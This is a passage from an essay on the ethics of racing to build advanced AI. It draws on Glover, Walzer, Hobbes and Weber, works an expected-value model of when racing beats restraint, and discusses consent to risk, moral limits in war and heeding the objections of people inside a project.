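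The philosopher Jonathan Glover shared the utilitarian's interest in results but was suspicious of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. His *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) discusses a scientist in George's position and a government that sells arms to South Africa because another country otherwise would. The excuse would permit almost anything, since, as Glover observes, someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or as chief torturer for the South African police. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, he accepts that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong. He argues that such acts are rarer than people think.

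A scientist who refuses can spend his time on something useful, which the person who takes the job in his place might not have done. Other scientists will notice why he refused, and the field may lose some of its respectability. He can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead takes the job and secretly works slowly, he will have to lie every day, and he may find it hard to confine the lying to his job. Glover adds that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Joseph Rotblat fits this account fairly well. The Manhattan Project continued after he left, but he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences. However, physicists who had stayed at Los Alamos joined the same campaign, so leaving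 early was not essential to it.

Glover grants that side effects won't always decide the matter. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other offers, might be right to take the job.

Glover is stricter about harms that many people cause together. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No bandit now noticeably harms any one villager, but the villagers end up with no lunch again. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is still one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, an AI company that adds slightly to a danger created by the whole industry should count its share rather than treat it as zero.

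Effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When some people sell a falling currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A security dilemma between two states is also a spiral. But Glover gives some support to people who want to race. A state that asked only "what if everyone did this?" might decide to disarm, and it might be destroyed if no other state did the same. He thinks one has to ask what others will really do.

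The excuse changes when a government uses it. The scientist says that it makes little difference who does the work, but a government that wants to race says that it makes an enormous difference, because it would use the technology well and its rival would use it badly. The government therefore can't also say that its own conduct doesn't matter. Its rival can reason the same way. A Chinese engineer who fears American dominance could take a weapons job on the same grounds as an American who fears Chinese dominance, and each would be part of the other's justification.

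### How bad would the rival's victory have to be?

An example with invented numbers shows what the prudential argument needs in order to work. A country values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by its rival at *v*, and a disaster at 0. If it races, it has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If it holds back, those chances fall to 30 and 10 per cent. Disaster is equally likely whoever finishes first.

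The expected value of racing is

0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.56 + 0.24*v*,

and the expected value of restraint is

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7*v*) = 0.27 + 0.63*v*.

Racing is better when 0.29 is greater than 0.39*v*, which means when *v* is below about 0.74.

A person's *v* expresses a choice between risks rather than a rating of the Chinese government. Someone who puts *v* at 0.74 would be equally content with a certain, safe victory by the rival and with a gamble that offered a 74 per cent chance of her own side's safe victory and a 26 per cent chance of disaster. So anyone who favours racing on these figures must be willing to run at least a 26 per cent risk of disaster to stop the rival from winning. That is a large risk to accept if the disaster is human extinction. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" implies a *v* below zero, while "better red than dead" implies one above zero.

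The break-even value moves a long way when the other numbers change.

| Change to the example | Racing is better only if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Racing brings a 40 per cent chance of disaster | 0.33 |
| Racing gives only a 50 per cent chance of finishing first | 0.57 |
| The rival also holds back if we do, so that restraint gives a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and a 5 per cent chance of disaster | 0.36 |
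| Racing damages our own society, so that a victory won that way is worth only 0.8 | 0.46 |
| The rival is careless, and if it finishes first there is always a 20 per cent chance of disaster | 0.91 |

The four probabilities are questions of fact, even though nobody knows the answers. Intelligence reports, safety tests and the history of past races can all help to estimate them. Part of *v* is factual too, because it depends on what a victorious rival would do. How bad that would be compared with a disaster is a moral judgement, and no amount of spying on Chinese laboratories can supply it. (In the model of racing and safety by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's enmity is simply 1 − *v*.)

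Giving our own victory a value of 1 is also a judgement. A Chinese official doing the same sum would give that value to China's victory. A farmer in Kenya might not care which side won, as long as the outcome was safe. For her, *v* is 1, and racing is clearly worse, at 0.80 against 0.90 for not racing.

A politician who says only that China will win if America stops has supplied one of the five numbers.

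### What the sum leaves out

The calculation includes the probability of a disaster but leaves out whether people agreed to the risk. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. A global disaster would harm them as much as anyone, but they have no vote in either country. In a later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis expects Terrans to call Cosmists "supremely selfish" because anyone who builds artilects gambles with other people's lives too. In the example, racing raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. If the disaster killed everyone, that would mean about 800 million additional expected deaths.

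Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single person could then veto railways or vaccines. Holding back also puts people at risk without asking them, and the people of Taiwan might suffer badly from a Chinese victory. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable standard, under which one may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this standard, since the people drivers endanger also rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances. An AI race might meet it if other countries shared in the benefits and had a say in the precautions.

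The people of Melos had no say either when their magistrates chose to resist Athens. Thucydides records that the magistrates would not let the Athenian envoys address the citizens, and the envoys guessed that the magistrates were afraid the citizens might be persuaded.

Most moral traditions also forbid some acts even in a good cause. Soldiers on the just side of a war may not massacre civilians to win it sooner. Germany's government admitted to breaking such a limit in August 1914. On the day German troops invaded neutral Belgium, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told parliament that the invasion broke international law. He said that France had been ready to invade, that "France could wait, we could not", and that Germany would make good the wrong once it had reached its military goal. But the French government had forbidden its army to enter Belgium first. German troops killed more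 than 5,000 Belgian civilians that year, and the invasion brought Britain into the war.

Bethmann Hollweg at least saw that necessity would not make invading Belgium right. He thought it gave Germany an excuse, and that Germany would owe Belgium compensation. People who say a technology race leaves them no choice seldom mention what they would owe to anyone they harmed.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer allowed a narrow exception, which he called supreme emergency, to the rule against attacking civilians. He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities while it stood almost alone against Hitler, because the danger was both close and monstrous. He thought the bombing was no longer justified once the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the war and Britain had other ways to win. Many philosophers reject this exception, and even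 if one accepts it, it lasts only as long as the emergency. A race in AI may last for decades, so officials who treat all of it "as if we were at war", in Hegseth's phrase, would make the exception permanent.

People who object on moral grounds may also have noticed a danger. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb gave military and technical reasons along with moral ones. People close to a project often notice a hazard before they can prove it, and may first express it as unease about the work. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against flying in such cold weather. A senior manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers approved the launch, and all seven people aboard died.

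How much an objection should change the estimate depends on who is making it. Suppose a government thinks that racing has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Its own researchers would protest 80 per cent of the time if that were where the project was heading, and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. When they do protest, the chance of disaster becomes

0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.24) = 40 per cent.

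If the danger comes from haste, so that restraint still carries a 10 per cent risk, the break-even value of *v* falls from 0.74 to 0.33. Someone who protests about every new technology gives officials no information about how dangerous a particular one is, so they can reasonably discount him. But an official who decides beforehand to override all objections will also miss the useful warnings and misjudge the harm of advancing.

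### What a government owes its citizens

A defender of racing can reply that all this is advice for private consciences, and that governments have a different duty. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that subjects owe obedience to a ruler only as long as he can protect them. Max Weber told students in Munich in 1919 that a politician has to answer for the foreseeable results of his actions, including results that depend on other people's wickedness. A chemist who gives up a job for her principles sacrifices only her own interests and perhaps her family's, while a president who gives up a decisive weapon for his puts millions of other people in danger. The Moriori elders likewise decided for others when they kept Nunuku's law, because younger men wanted to fight.

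This is a serious reply, and it refutes the idea that a government should avoid doing wrong whatever happens to its people. It also lets a government care more about its own citizens than about foreigners, and so judge a rival's victory by how it would affect those citizens. But they would die in a disaster too. In the example, racing doubles their risk of one, so a government that races to protect them from China has to show that racing makes them safer overall. The duty to protect citizens also doesn't justify every harm to other people, just as a bodyguard may put his client's safety before a stranger's but may not use the stranger as a shield.

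If the government is acting for its citizens, they are entitled to some say in how much risk it takes on their behalf. Estimates of Chinese progress may have to stay secret, but officials can ask publicly, without revealing secrets to China, how great a risk of disaster people would accept to prevent Chinese dominance.
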